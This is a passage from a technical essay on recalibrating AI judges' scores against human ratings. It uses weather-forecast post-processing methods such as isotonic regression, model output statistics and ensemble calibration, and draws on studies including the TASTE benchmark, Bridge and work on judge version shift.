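Recalibration cannot bring the error below 0.20 because the judge gave every answer within each group of five the same score, and no function of the score can tell those answers apart. There are 24 pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer. The judge scores the correct answer higher in 12, lower in 2 and the same in 10, and recalibration changes none of these counts. In a later paper, Dimitriadis and colleagues make the general point that a strictly increasing map leaves the ROC curve unchanged. This curve is a standard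 plot of discrimination that compares the hit rate with the false alarm rate at every threshold.

Anyone who plans to recalibrate should therefore choose a judge by its discrimination, not its raw error. The later paper compares four forecasts of solar flares. Trinity College Dublin's forecast separated flare days from quiet days better than the Korean Space Weather Agency's, but it predicted flares too often and had the worse Brier score (0.193 against 0.184). Recalibration would probably reverse the order of their scores. To compare many forecasts, the paper plots discrimination against miscalibration, with a line where the two are equal. Any forecast below the line does worse than always predicting the base rate, and the judge in the example would fall just below it.

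Ten answers are far too few for firm conclusions about a real judge. Even if answers scored 0.9 were correct 90% of the time, about 8% of samples of five would contain three or fewer correct answers.

### Judges close to guessing

On some tasks, an AI evaluator's judgments contain little discrimination to recover. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can predict which of two AI safety research proposals an experienced researcher prefers. A system based on Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals, three for each of 45 research questions. Ten safety researchers scored the proposals from 1 to 5, with four researchers on each question. They first worked alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark consists of 92 pairs for which one researcher was strongly confident about both proposals and scored them at least two points apart.

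Each model stated the probability that one proposal would win. The team averaged this probability over both orders of the proposals and over prompts with and without the research questions, then counted the proposal with an average above 50% as the model's choice. The 19 models agreed with the researchers on between 41% and 60% of pairs. Baig and colleagues put the accuracy of other experienced researchers at 77%. That estimate depends partly on which pairs they removed to stop a few proposals from dominating, and other choices of pairs to remove gave estimates between 70% and 82%.

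Only the best model, Fable 5, scored above chance, and only narrowly. This is weak evidence of skill, because 19 models guessing independently on 92 pairs would be expected to range from about 40% to 60%. Fable 5's accuracy also rose from 48% to 60% when it reasoned for longer, and by as much when it scored proposals one at a time, which is slightly stronger evidence. Baig and colleagues also note that Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol scored near chance despite being among the leading models on general tests of AI agents, so greater general ability did not by itself bring better judgment of research proposals.

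A reader of the *TASTE* announcement on LessWrong objected that neither the researchers nor Fable 5 had a fair chance. The reader estimated that the researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, which matches the schedule in the paper, and said that Fable 5 wrote little reasoning and had no web search. More effort from both might raise the scores. But many judges in everyday use work just as quickly, and recalibration has to start from their verdicts.

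Suppose a judge picks the researchers' favourite 60% of the time and its stated probabilities carry no further information. If it always gives its choice a probability of 0.9, its Brier score is 0.33. Recalibration replaces 0.9 with 0.6 and lowers the score to 0.24, a cut of more than a quarter. But the judge still makes the same choices, and its score is barely better than the 0.25 it would get by always giving 50%. A judge that was right 77% of the time could reach 0.18.

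If a judge is exactly 50% accurate and its stated probabilities carry no information, the correct map is a flat line at the base rate, which is about 50% here because the order of the proposals is arbitrary. The corrected judge is perfectly calibrated, but its probabilities don't help identify the better proposal.

When a judge does worse than chance, the isotonic fit is also flat. Suppose a judge gives the first proposal a 0.2 probability of winning in ten pairs, and the proposal wins six of them. In another ten pairs the judge gives it 0.8, and it wins four. The observed win rate falls from 0.6 to 0.4 as the score rises, so the algorithm merges the two groups and gives every pair 0.5. The Brier score improves from 0.40 to 0.25, and all of the improvement comes from removing miscalibration.

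Reversing this judge's verdicts would do slightly better, with a score of 0.24. An isotonic fit cannot reverse them, usually for good reason. With 92 pairs, accuracy has to fall below about 40% before chance becomes an unlikely explanation, and a reversal based on bad luck would make future verdicts worse. Straight-line and Platt fits lack this constraint, so a small anchor set can give them a negative slope, which reverses the judge's ranking without warning. Anyone fitting them should check the slope's sign.

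Dimitriadis and colleagues consider it natural to assume that the curve never decreases, and note that forecasters routinely dismiss downward stretches as artifacts. That assumption is safer for rain forecasts than for AI judges, which may give higher scores for something people dislike. A CORP diagram would show such a judge as a flat line, just as it would a judge that guesses. Plotting the simple average outcome at each score next to the isotonic curve distinguishes the two.

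A judge that guesses can also look better than it is. If it gives each of 92 pairs a different probability, the isotonic curve will usually still rise a little, because it fits chance upward trends in the data. Discrimination measured on those same pairs would average about 0.011, which is about the same as the 0.010 of a judge with real 60% accuracy, like the one above. Overfitting raises measured miscalibration by the same amount, so both components are too high in small samples, and testing whether the discrimination is real requires fresh items.

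An evaluator can discriminate better only by giving different verdicts. Longer reasoning apparently helped Fable 5 do this. Showing models the researchers' earlier ratings helped some models but not others. Judging by their explanations, many relied on simple clues, such as which techniques a particular researcher tends to like, which may explain the mixed results.

### Ratings and repeated scores

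Reliability diagrams for rain forecasts cover events that either happen or do not, but many human judgments of AI output are ratings. *Regression Diagnostics meets Forecast Evaluation* (Gneiting and Resin, 2022) extends the method to ratings. The vertical axis becomes the average rating, squared error replaces the Brier score, and the three components keep their meaning, with uncertainty now measured by the variance of the human ratings.

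The eight answers from the worked example of isotonic regression can show this. The judge used a ten-point scale and people used a five-point one, so the judge's scores need halving first. The mean squared error is then 0.50 for the halved scores, 0.15 after isotonic correction, and 1.50 for a constant prediction of the average rating. Miscalibration is therefore 0.50 − 0.15 = 0.35, discrimination is 1.50 − 0.15 = 1.35, and 0.35 − 1.35 + 1.50 = 0.50. Fitting the correction to the same eight answers inflates the discrimination figure. Still, this judge is far better at separating good answers from bad ones than at placing them on the scale, and recalibration helps most in such cases.

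Publishing the three components beside the diagram shows differences that may not be visible in the diagram alone. Gneiting and Resin use them to compare two models that predict the size of a butterfly population. Both are well calibrated, but one distinguishes large populations from small ones much better.

The reliability diagram for ratings shows only averages. To check how well a judge predicts the number of very low ratings, a team can draw an ordinary yes-or-no diagram for each threshold, such as a rating of 2 or lower, using the judge's stated or fitted probability that a rating falls in that range.

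Many judges return only whole numbers from 1 to 5, so the diagram needs no bins and consists of five dots joined by lines. Averaging three such judges, as the Johannesburg team did, raises the number of possible scores to 13, some of which may be rare. A bar chart beneath the curve should therefore show how many answers received each score, so readers can see which dots are based on only two or three.

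Bins can hide a judge's errors. They become tempting again when judges state probabilities, because these can take many more distinct values. Suppose a judge gives 50 answers a score of 0.82 and another 50 a score of 0.88, and people approve 74% of the first group and 96% of the second. In a bin from 0.8 to 0.9, the average score is 0.85 and the approval rate is 85%. The bin's point lies exactly on the diagonal, although the judge's scores are 8 percentage points too high in the first group and 8 too low in the second.

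### A fault that 17 bins concealed

Bins this coarse hid a fault in isotonic distributional regression, a method that weather researchers had used for several years and that fits a separate isotonic curve for every threshold. The method had a reputation for well-calibrated forecasts, but Biegert, Resin and colleagues (2026) found in *On the Calibration of Isotonic Distributional Regression* that its calibration was less even than it looked.

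The usual check records, for each observed outcome, the probability that the forecast gave to that outcome or a lower one. If a forecast gave a 70% probability to wind speeds of up to 6 metres per second, and the wind blew at 6, the value is 0.7. When the forecasts are right, these values spread evenly between 0 and 1. Researchers normally plot them in 10 to 20 bins and look for a flat histogram.

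Biegert and colleagues applied the method to three-day wind forecasts from an AI weather model, fitting each point on a global grid separately. They tested the forecasts on 2020, which they had left out of the fitting. With 17 bins, the histogram looked much as it should. With 100 bins, tall spikes appeared at ½, ⅓, ⅔, ¼ and ¾. A simulation with two million test values produced the same spikes.

Simple fractions occur too often among the fitted probabilities because isotonic regression puts answers into groups. Each group's fitted probability is the share of its members that fall below the threshold, so a group of six can only produce multiples of ⅙. Any group with an even number of members can produce ½, but ⅓ needs a multiple of three and ¼ a multiple of four. In the earlier example, the three answers' ⅓ probability of a rating of 4 or more arose in the same way.

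The fault did little harm to accuracy. Smoothing the forecasts removed most of the spikes and left the overall error almost unchanged (0.4395 against 0.4397 for wind), but it introduced new departures from an even spread. Biegert and colleagues regard a well-calibrated form of smoothing as an open problem. The explanation for the spikes assumes outcomes that can take any value, such as wind speed, so a judge corrected towards five-point ratings should not show them. Anyone who checks a judge with a histogram should still repeat the check with much finer bins if there are enough data to fill them.

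### Shared prompts and hidden subgroups

The uncertainty bands assume that the items are independent, or at least that their order carries no information. Anchor sets for AI judges often violate this assumption. They may contain several answers to the same prompt, and a judge that misunderstands the prompt is likely to misjudge all of them. The 92 pairs in *TASTE* draw on only 50 proposals, some of which appear in ten pairs, so a model that misreads one proposal can get ten verdicts wrong. Bands computed as if such items were independent are too narrow. Baig and colleagues resampled whole prompts instead of single pairs for their agreement figures, and the same approach works for reliability diagrams.

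Calibration over all items can also hide large errors in parts of the data. Suppose a judge gives 100 answers a score of 0.7 and people approve 70 of them. The diagram shows a point on the diagonal. But if half the answers are short and half are long, people may have approved 45 of the 50 short ones and only 25 of the 50 long ones. The judge's score is then 0.2 too low for short answers and 0.2 too high for long ones. If one system wrote all the short answers and another all the long ones, the judge would rate the two systems as equal, although people approved 90% of the first system's answers and 50% of the second's.

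Recalibration has nothing to correct here, since the average at 0.7 is already right. The Brier score for these answers is 0.21, and no function of the judge's score can lower it. Using the length of the answer as well would lower it to 0.17. Gneiting and Resin leave such information out of their framework, following the principle that an evaluation should depend only on the forecast and the outcome. That makes sense for comparing forecasters, but a company that uses a judge to compare systems needs to know whether the judge treats those systems alike.

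*TASTE* contains a possible case of this. Fable 5 agreed with the researchers on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals came from different research questions, compared with 60% of all 92 pairs. If both figures come from the same runs, it agreed with them on only about four of the 18 pairs that shared a question. Best-of-n selection requires this kind of choice, between answers to the same prompt. Models seem to have given too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question, which the researchers were told not to focus on. Hiding the question raised the models' accuracy on these 18 pairs by 17 percentage points. A single curve fitted to all 92 pairs would make Fable 5 underconfident on pairs from different questions and overconfident on pairs that share one.

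## Correcting with more than the score, as weather services do

A correction can treat short and long answers differently only if it uses their length as well as the judge's score. American weather forecasters began fitting corrections with several inputs, often about ten, in the late 1960s.

### Model output statistics

A numerical weather model calculates pressure, wind and humidity over a coarse grid, while the public wants to know whether it will rain in a particular town. Model output statistics (MOS) connects the two with a regression fitted to past model output and the local weather that followed:

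*Y* = *a*₀ + *a*₁*X*₁ + *a*₂*X*₂ + … + *a*ₖ*X*ₖ

*Y* is the estimate of the local weather, such as tomorrow's maximum temperature. The *X*s are the predictors, and the coefficients minimize the squared error on past cases. According to Dallavalle's *Post-Processing Weather Prediction Model Output in the United States National Weather Service*, the predictors came from the weather model, recent local observations, and geography and climate. The first product, a map of rain probabilities for the eastern United States, appeared in February 1969. In January 1972, a version for the whole mainland replaced forecasts that meteorologists had made by judgment.

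A weather model produces far more numbers than a regression can use, so the developers chose predictors by forward selection. The procedure first picks the variable that explains the most variance in the observations, then repeatedly adds the one that explains the most remaining variance. It stops at a preset number of predictors, or when no candidate would explain more than a preset amount of additional variance. For maximum temperature, the developers settled on ten predictors.

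For a judge, *Y* is the human rating, *X*₁ is the judge's score, and the other predictors can be anything a program can measure about the answer or the prompt. The recalibration map estimates E[*H* | *J* = *j*, *X* = *x*], the average human rating among items with the same score and features. Many early MOS predictors were yes-or-no variables, such as whether humidity exceeded a cutoff. A variable for "longer than 300 words" works the same way and lets the effect of length level off.

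The forecasters also learned to correct the quantity they planned to report. They had separate equations for the east–west and north–south components of the wind, but wind speeds calculated from the two corrected components were too low on average, so they fitted a third equation for speed. A similar error can occur with AI judges. Suppose half the answers in a group deserve a 5 for accuracy and a 3 for safety, and the other half deserve the reverse. Corrected scores of 4 on both scales would be right on average. But if a team reports each answer's lower mark, it will report 4 when the correct figure is always 3. The team should fit a correction directly to the lower mark.

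### Perfect prog and the model's own bias

Before MOS, forecasters used a method called "perfect prog", short for perfect prognosis. They worked out from past observations how local weather depended on the actual state of the atmosphere, then applied that relationship to the model's forecast as if the forecast were perfect. Any bias in the model therefore carried over into the local forecast. MOS instead relates local weather to what the model predicted, so its coefficients correct for the model's usual errors.

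A team could make the perfect-prog mistake with a judge. Suppose people count the factual errors in a set of answers and find that each error lowers the human rating by half a point from 5. The team then applies this formula to a judge's error counts for new answers, but the judge finds only half of the errors. People would rate an answer with four errors 3, but the judge finds two, so the formula gives it a 4. If the team had instead regressed human ratings on the judge's own counts, the formula would deduct a full point per error found and give the answer a 3.

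Perfect prog has the advantage of being able to use decades of observations without needing any past forecasts. MOS needs a history of forecasts from a model that has barely changed, which is hard to get when developers keep upgrading the model. Dallavalle reports that in early tests, MOS predicted maximum temperatures about as accurately as an existing perfect-prog system but less accurately than the official forecasts.

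### Answer length and other features

Suppose a team fits a regression to its anchor set and gets

corrected rating = 1.2 + 0.5 × judge score + 0.2 × length in hundreds of words.

| Answer | Judge score | Length | Corrected rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 100 words | 1.2 + 2.0 + 0.2 = 3.4 |
| B | 3 | 400 words | 1.2 + 1.5 + 0.8 = 3.5 |

The judge scored A higher, but B has the higher corrected rating. An increasing function of the score alone could never reverse their order. Adding features can therefore improve discrimination as well as calibration, but it can also make discrimination worse if the length coefficient is wrong.

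Bridge, the method of Maia Polo and colleagues, applies this idea to both ratings and comparisons. It assumes that people have an underlying preference *Z*ₕ for each answer, and that the judge's score on the same kind of scale is

*Z*ⱼ = *βZ*ₕ + *γ*₁*X*₁ + *γ*₂*X*₂ + …

where the *X*s are features such as length. If a judge answers yes or no, *Z*ⱼ is the log odds of "yes", ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)). For ratings, the method finds the *Z*ⱼ that best reproduces the judge's probabilities for all the grades. Rearranging the equation gives *Z*ₕ = (*Z*ⱼ − *γ*₁*X*₁ − *γ*₂*X*₂ − …)/*β*. An ordinal logistic regression, which treats each grade as an interval on the underlying scale, then estimates *β*, the *γ*s and the boundaries between grades from the human ratings.

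The team tested six judges, from the small Llama-3.1-8B to GPT-4.1, on 2,780 answers from BiGGen Bench and 5,000 pairs from Chatbot Arena, a site where users choose between two anonymous models' answers. They fitted the corrections on between 20 and 320 human labels and repeated each fit ten times. Even without features, Bridge had better accuracy, calibration and log loss than the raw judges. Adding features lowered the log loss further on both datasets but clearly raised accuracy only on Chatbot Arena. Most of the improvement came from correcting the score alone.

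Maia Polo and colleagues measured 47 features, merging those that overlapped, to find out where judges and people differ. On both datasets, all six judges gave longer answers less credit than people did. The researchers conclude that judges favour brevity more than people do, contrary to the common view that judges are too fond of long answers. On Chatbot Arena, the judges also gave less credit for creativity and more for bold text than people did.

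That conclusion may not hold, because the equation for *Z*ⱼ has no term for the judge's random error. A judge could value length exactly as people do but give noisy scores. If better answers tend to be longer, length then provides additional evidence of quality, and the regression will give it extra weight even though the judge has no bias. The correction would still improve predictions of human ratings, but the coefficient wouldn't show whether the judge undervalues length.

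Features can also come from the judge's written rationale. In *Quantitative LLM Judges* (2025), Sahoo and colleagues leave the judge unchanged and fit a regression from its score and rationale to human ratings. This makes sense because a 4 that follows a list of three errors may need a different correction from a 4 that follows only praise. The regression needs the text as numbers, usually hundreds or thousands of them, so it also needs a strong penalty on large coefficients.

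### Separate equations or one for all

The weather service fitted separate equations for summer and winter, because a model's errors change with the season. It also fitted separate equations for each weather station where it had enough data. For wind, it considered about 200 cases per station sufficient. For rain, the early samples were too small, so the developers pooled all stations into one equation. Stations still got different forecasts, since each had its own predictor values. The developers also pooled the data for low cloud ceilings, which are too rare at any one station.

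Judges need separate maps when their scores relate differently to human ratings from one task to another. In *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, five judges and three people used three scales to rate the same answers to questions about culture. On task quality, the judges' agreement with people was 88% as high as people's agreement with one another. On the other two scales, which were more subjective, the figures were 58% and 66%. A single map for all three would give the judges' scores too little weight on task quality and too much on the other two.

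Developers can compromise between pooling all the data and splitting it into separate groups. When the temperature equations showed biases that varied from month to month within a season, the developers added the time of year as a predictor, which removed most of the bias without splitting the data again. A team with nine tasks could likewise fit one slope for the judge's score and a different intercept for each task, which takes ten coefficients instead of the 18 needed for nine separate lines. This model corrects for a judge that is stricter on some tasks than others, but not for one whose scores are informative on some tasks and nearly random on others.

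### Repeated verdicts and the spread among forecasts

Weather centres now run their models many times from slightly different starting conditions. When the runs disagree, the forecast is usually less certain. Gneiting, Raftery and colleagues, in *Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasting Using Ensemble Model Output Statistics and Minimum CRPS Estimation*, extended MOS to use this information. Their method, ensemble MOS, predicts a bell curve with

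mean = *a* + *b*₁*X*₁ + … + *b*ₘ*X*ₘ and variance = *c* + *dS*²,

where the *X*s are the forecasts from the *m* runs and *S*² is their variance. The mean corrects bias as in ordinary MOS. The variance formula is needed because the runs usually agree with one another too closely. With *c* = 2 and *d* = 1, for example, a day on which the runs' temperatures have a variance of 1 gets a standard deviation of 1.7 degrees, and a day with a variance of 9 gets 3.3 degrees. If the spread reveals nothing about the error, the fitted *d* will be close to 0 and every day will get the same uncertainty.

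The coefficients minimize the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which is the Brier score for "at most 10 degrees", "at most 11 degrees" and so on, added up over every possible threshold. A forecast gets credit for putting probability near the actual temperature, even if not exactly on it.

Sampling a judge repeatedly gives a similar spread. Dadkhahi, Trabelsi and colleagues (2025), in *Distribution-Calibrated Inference time compute for Thinking LLM-as-a-Judge*, had a judge compare two answers several times, half the time in each order, and allowed it to declare a tie. Majority voting treats a vote of 7 to 4 like one of 11 to 0. Their method keeps the full count. For *n* verdicts, of which *c*_A favour answer A, *c*_B favour answer B and *c*₀ are ties, it calculates

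*s* = ½ ln[(*c*_A + 1)/(*c*_B + 1)] and *t* = ln[(*c*₀ + 1)/(*n* + 1)].

The probabilities that people prefer A, prefer B or see a tie are then proportional to e^(*βs*), e^(−*βs*) and e^(*η* + *γt*). The method fits *β*, *η* and *γ* to a small set of human labels by minimizing a version of CRPS for three ordered outcomes. It then chooses the verdict with the lowest expected error, where mistaking a tie for a win counts as an error of 1 and picking the wrong winner counts as 2. It therefore names a winner only if that answer's probability exceeds 50%.

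If *β* = 1, *η* = 1 and *γ* = 0.5, for example, a judge's vote of 7 to 4 for A with one tie gives probabilities of 41% for A, 34% for a tie and 25% for B, so the verdict is a tie. A vote of 11 to 0 for A with one tie gives A a probability of 72%, so A wins. Majority voting would pick A both times.

Dadkhahi and colleagues tested this on two sets of translations and six tasks from RewardBench 2, a benchmark for models that score answers. They fitted on 5% of each dataset and averaged the results over 100 random splits. The table gives the average error with 12 verdicts per pair from Gemini 2.5 Flash. The "always a tie" column is calculated from the share of ties in each dataset.

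| Task | Ties in the reference labels | Always a tie | Majority vote | Calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 53% | 0.47 | 0.65 | 0.45 |
| Precise instructions | 50% | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.41 |
| Mathematics | 50% | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.29 |
| Safety | 50% | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.29 |
| Chinese–English translation | 18% | 0.82 | 0.53 | 0.50 |

Calibration had the lowest error on all eight tasks. On all six RewardBench tasks, going from 4 verdicts to 12 reduced the error with calibration but increased it with majority voting.

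Part of the gain came from learning how often to declare a tie. On factuality, majority voting called only about 6% of pairs ties, although more than half were ties. On the Chinese–English translations, it called 49% of pairs ties, compared with 18% in the human labels. The tie rate on the RewardBench tasks depends on how the team built the pairs, often from two accepted or two rejected answers, so a different mix would need different coefficients. The calibrated judge was barely better than declaring a tie every time on factuality, but it was much better on mathematics and safety, so the votes themselves were informative there.

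The translation data included ratings from eight people. With 12 verdicts, the calibrated judge agreed with the majority of the other raters more often than seven of the eight did. Repeated verdicts average out the judge's random variation but not its biases.

### Panels of judges

Different judges can provide more independent opinions than one judge asked repeatedly, but they often share biases. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), two small judges' scores correlated at 0.53 with each other but at only 0.28 and 0.34 with human ratings. Both judges were too generous, so averaging their scores would not have removed the bias. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) found something similar with three judges of legal reasoning about European human rights cases. On comprehensiveness, the judges agreed with one another more than three human annotators did (0.41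 against 0.09, where 1 is perfect agreement). Each judge's scores correlated with the average human score at only 0.16 to 0.33. When annotators agree so little, even an excellent judge cannot match their average closely, but the judges' agreement clearly did not come from reproducing the human view.

Ensemble MOS corrects for shared bias by using past errors to estimate how much weight to give each forecast and how much the spread among forecasts understates the uncertainty. The same approach can work for a panel of AI judges, with each judge's score as a predictor of the human rating.

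*Who Judges the Judge?* compares several ways to combine the scores of ten judges. Its own method, Jury-on-Demand, weights the judges separately for each answer. For each judge, a model uses features such as length, readability and topic to predict whether the judge's score will be close to the human one. The system then averages the scores of the judges with the highest predicted reliability, weighted by that reliability. The table shows the rank correlation with human ratings (Kendall's tau) on one of six tests, which asked whether answers were supported by the documents they drew on.

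| Method | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Average of all ten judges | 0.58 |
| Best single judge | 0.63 |
| Fixed regression weights | 0.65 |
| Jury-on-Demand | 0.68 |

Fixed weights from an ordinary regression, much like those in MOS, achieved most of the improvement over a simple average. But when the task was to judge whether answers were complete, they did worse than the simple average on all three datasets, while Jury-on-Demand did better.

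Varying the weights helps when a judge is weak on one kind of answer. Gemini 2.0 Flash was about as good as other judges on short answers, but it often gave full marks to long answers that their source documents did not support, so Jury-on-Demand chose it less often for long answers. But the method can also discard useful judges, because it counts a judge as unreliable whenever its score is far from the human one. A judge that is always one point too strict would count as unreliable, even though adding a point to its scores would make it accurate. The team did try correcting the judges' scores, which sometimes brought them closer to human ratings and sometimes amplified the judges' bias.

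Li argues that teams should usually keep weak judges and calibrate the whole panel. Suppose one judge is right 80% of the time and another 60%, and their errors are independent. The best guess always follows the stronger judge, but the weaker one helps estimate how likely that guess is to be right. The stronger judge is right 86% of the time when the two agree and 73% when they disagree. Using these two probabilities instead of a constant 80% lowers the Brier score from 0.160 to 0.156. A judge that is right 30% of the time is as informative as one that is right 70% of the time, provided the team knows to reverse its verdicts.

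To test this, Li used four benchmarks with known correct answers and panels of 38 to 174 judges. The method weights each judge by the log odds of its accuracy, then applies beta calibration to the panel's combined probability. Before calibration, keeping only the most accurate judges looked better. On JudgeBench, the best five were right on 79% of pairs, compared with 74% for the full panel of 38. After calibration, the full panel had a lower log loss than the best three or five judges on all four benchmarks. It beat the best five by 0.016 to 0.019 on JudgeBench and by 0.006 to 0.013 on RewardBench 2.

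Larger panels were not always better. On LLMBar, the ten most accurate judges did very slightly better than all 53, two of which had accuracies of 41% and 45%. Another LLMBar judge gave a readable verdict on only 54% of pairs. On RewardBench 2, adding four small judges with some missing verdicts to the existing 174 slightly increased the loss, though they helped under a different method of combining votes. Li advises reviewing any judge with fewer than 90% readable verdicts, and removing it if that figure is around 70% or lower or its accuracy is reliably below chance.

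The theoretical argument is sound, but the experiment is weak evidence for it. The near-perfect results after calibration, described earlier, probably arose because almost all the pairs had the same correct label. A flexible curve could then succeed by always predicting that label, regardless of the judges' outputs. This would also explain why temperature scaling, which cannot move a probability from one side of 50% to the other, reduced the log loss much less than beta calibration did. If so, the small differences in loss show how close each curve's predictions came to certainty, and are little evidence of which panel was better.

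### Too many predictors, and effects people value

Each added predictor increases the risk that the regression will fit noise. Suppose a team has 40 anchor items and measures 47 features that are unrelated to each other and to human ratings. Forward selection will still find one that appears to explain about 15% of the variance. Adding 20 useless features to a regression on those 40 items will roughly double the squared error on new answers. A penalty on large coefficients reduces this risk, and a test on held-out items shows whether the extra features help.

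Maia Polo and colleagues checked how much data it takes to identify the features on which judges and people differ. Using a tenth of the Chatbot Arena data, about 500 comparisons, they detected only 8% of the differences that were significant in the full dataset. Two-thirds of the differences they detected were not significant in the full dataset. A team with 100 anchor items should therefore choose one or two features in advance, such as length or task, rather than search through dozens.

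The effects of features that occur together are especially hard to separate. In another test, the team simulated human ratings with GPT-4o-mini, then told the same model to mark down answers that contained headings. The regression detected a penalty on headings, but estimated a penalty on lists three times as large. The combined correction might still predict well for similar answers, but it could fail on answers that have lists without headings. The coefficients would also mislead anyone who read them as an explanation.

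A team can also do harm by removing an effect that people value. If the judge already gives length too little credit, as the Bridge results suggest is common, deducting points for length moves its scores further from human ratings. The team should use the anchor set to decide whether to add or subtract points for length, and how many. The right correction may also differ by topic. Maia Polo and colleagues found no significant differences between judges and people on technical questions, although the smaller sample made differences harder to detect.

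Even a correctly estimated length coefficient describes only the answers people rated. People may have rated longer answers higher because those answers explained more, but padding a short answer with filler would also raise its corrected score without improving it. This is a serious problem if developers train a system on the corrected score.

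## When a fitted correction stops holding

A recalibration map describes the judge, prompts and systems behind its anchor set, and all three can change after a team fits the map. Weather forecasters knew about this problem from the start. When Bob Glahn and Dale Lowry presented MOS in 1968, they said the weather model had to change little while forecasters collected the sample and be "essentially the same when the technique is used" (quoted in Dallavalle).

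That condition was hard to meet even then. Two early MOS products, for maximum temperature and for the chance of frozen precipitation, had leftover biases, which Glahn and Lowry suspected came from changes to the weather model during the sampling period.

### Weather models that kept changing

In *MOS-2000*, Dallavalle and Erickson say the weather service's rule of thumb is that reliable equations need two years of forecasts, and that rarer events such as severe weather need more. The service fits summer and winter separately, so two years of data include only two seasons of each. Meanwhile, faster computers let developers upgrade the models more often, and each upgrade can change the errors that the equations were fitted to correct.

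An upgrade can make the corrected forecasts better or worse. The Meteorological Development Laboratory, the part of the weather service that produces MOS, reports tests of one upgrade in *Impact of May 15, 2001 changes to the AVN/MRF model* (2001). The lab applied its existing equations to a new version of the global model, which made the corrected temperatures cooler. In February the old forecasts had been slightly too warm, so the cooling made them more accurate in most of the country. In late April the same change increased the average error in maximum temperatures by up to 0.5°F.

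A larger change came in June 2006, when the weather service replaced its main regional model. Antolik and Baker (2009) report a three-month trial of the old equations on the new model in *On the Ability to Develop MOS Guidance with Short Dependent Samples*. Temperature forecasts became up to 25% less accurate at the shortest range, while rain probabilities worsened by no more than about 5%. Antolik and Baker think the rain equations lost less accuracy because they were fitted to pooled data from stations with similar climates, which made them less sensitive to local changes in the model.

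In April 2019 the service ended a MOS product based on its global ensemble forecasts. Craven (2019), in *Service Change Notice 19-23*, explains that the product had not been updated for more than ten years and ran on a computer system that was about to be shut down. The notice does not mention a loss of accuracy, so the case mainly illustrates the work needed to maintain a correction. The service directed users to a newer product with updated equations.

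### Keeping, rerunning and blending models

After the 2006 upgrade, the weather service kept a version of the old model running just to supply input to the old equations. This protected the temperature forecasts but used computing time, and forecasters could not see the model output behind the forecasts they received. The service ended this arrangement in December 2008, when it introduced new equations.

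Another remedy is to run the new model on past days whose weather is known. Hamill, Whitaker and Mullen, in *Reforecasts*, ran a 1998 version of the global model 15 times for every day from 1979 onwards. With corrections fitted to this archive, the old, coarse model predicted the weather in the second week ahead better than the higher-resolution forecasts then in use. Three years of reruns were nearly as good as 24 for predicting light rain, but the longer archive clearly helped with heavy rain.

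Reruns compete with current forecasts for computing time. Antolik and Baker consider two or three years of reruns enough for most purposes, provided the reruns use exactly the model version in operation. They suggest rerunning only every third or fourth day over a longer period to cover more kinds of weather with the same computing time.

Canada's weather service blends old and new data in a system called updateable MOS. Fitting a linear regression requires only the number of past cases, the sum of each variable, and the sums of their squares and products. The service stores these totals separately for each model version and combines them with weights. It begins using a new model's data after about 30 cases and phases out the old data as the new sample approaches 300.

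The system gives new cases extra weight so that the equations adapt quickly. For rain, each new case counts as up to 1.6 cases, and the system scales down the old ones to keep the total at 300. For example, 35 new cases at full weight count as 56, and 600 old cases share the remaining 244. The new cases then make up 19% of the total weight, compared with 6% if all cases counted equally.

The Canadians used this system for a major upgrade in September 2001. They had run the new model alongside the old one for six weeks, so from the first day the equations were based partly on the new model's forecasts. Over the next three weeks, the equations slightly overcorrected temperatures, probably because they still relied mostly on the old model, which had larger errors. Even so, they did better than the older perfect-prog equations.

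Antolik and Baker also found that equations fitted to one winter of data from the new model and one from the old did slightly better than equations fitted to the new model's data alone. They warn that combining data this way works only if the two models are similar, and would probably fail for models of very different design.

### New judge versions

Replacing a judge with a new version is the closest equivalent to upgrading a weather model. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) had three judges and their successors score the same machine learning research proposals. The table shows the change in average score (in standard deviations), the share of the top 30% of proposals that changed, and the share of proposal pairs that tied.

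| Upgrade | Change in average | Change in top 30% | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | 0.33 more lenient | 37% | 18% |
| Gemma 3 to 4 | 0.11 stricter | 39% | 26% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2 | 0.45 more lenient | 59% | 86% |

Qwen became more lenient, and Gemma's change was small enough to be chance. Mistral's average is misleading because the new version gave 93% of the proposals the same score. These results contradict the common belief that newer judges are stricter.

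No recalibration map can separate those proposals. The new Mistral judge still wrote specific reasons for each one, and when Zhang and Yang asked it only to list defects, it found more in flawed proposals than in sound ones. Rewording the scoring prompt restored part of the spread in scores. The same version scored code reviews without this fault, so checking it on code reviews would not have revealed the problem with proposals.

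Zhang and Yang recommend testing a new judge with about 200 calls on a fixed set of items. If the scores have bunched together, the team should not use the judge. If the order of items has changed more than it does when the same judge scores them twice, the team should rescore everything with the new judge. If only the average has moved, recalibration is enough. In their data, a single increasing curve from old scores to new ones removed the average difference but less than 8% of the variation in how individual proposals' scores changed.

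That last result matters most to a team that wants new scores to be comparable with old ones. A team that has human ratings can instead run the new judge on its anchor set and fit a new map from its scores to the ratings. It is then not a problem if the new judge ranks items differently from the old one, and the new ranking may be better. Gemma 4, for example, separated sound test proposals from flawed ones almost four times as well as Gemma 3 did.

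A map fitted to a noisy judge has a shallow slope, because much of the difference between the judge's scores is chance. If you keep that map after switching to a less noisy judge, it will understate real differences between answers.

### New prompts and tasks

A fitted correction usually holds if nothing changes. In *Who Drifted* (2026), researchers used 600 items from a public dataset to fit corrections that brought a cheap judge's scores closer to a stronger judge's, then tested the corrections on the next 600. The average error was close to zero for every quality the judges scored, but new items from the same dataset are an easy test.

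Agreement can fall even if the judge stays the same. *PromptOps* (2026) calls this "judge drift" and lists changes in user behaviour, company policy and the mix of cases among the causes. Suppose that, among answers the judge scores 4, people give the coding answers an average of 4 and the medical answers an average of 3. If 20% of these answers are medical, the fitted correction turns a 4 into a 3.8. If the medical share later rises to 60%, the correct value falls to 3.4, although neither the judge nor people's standards have changed.

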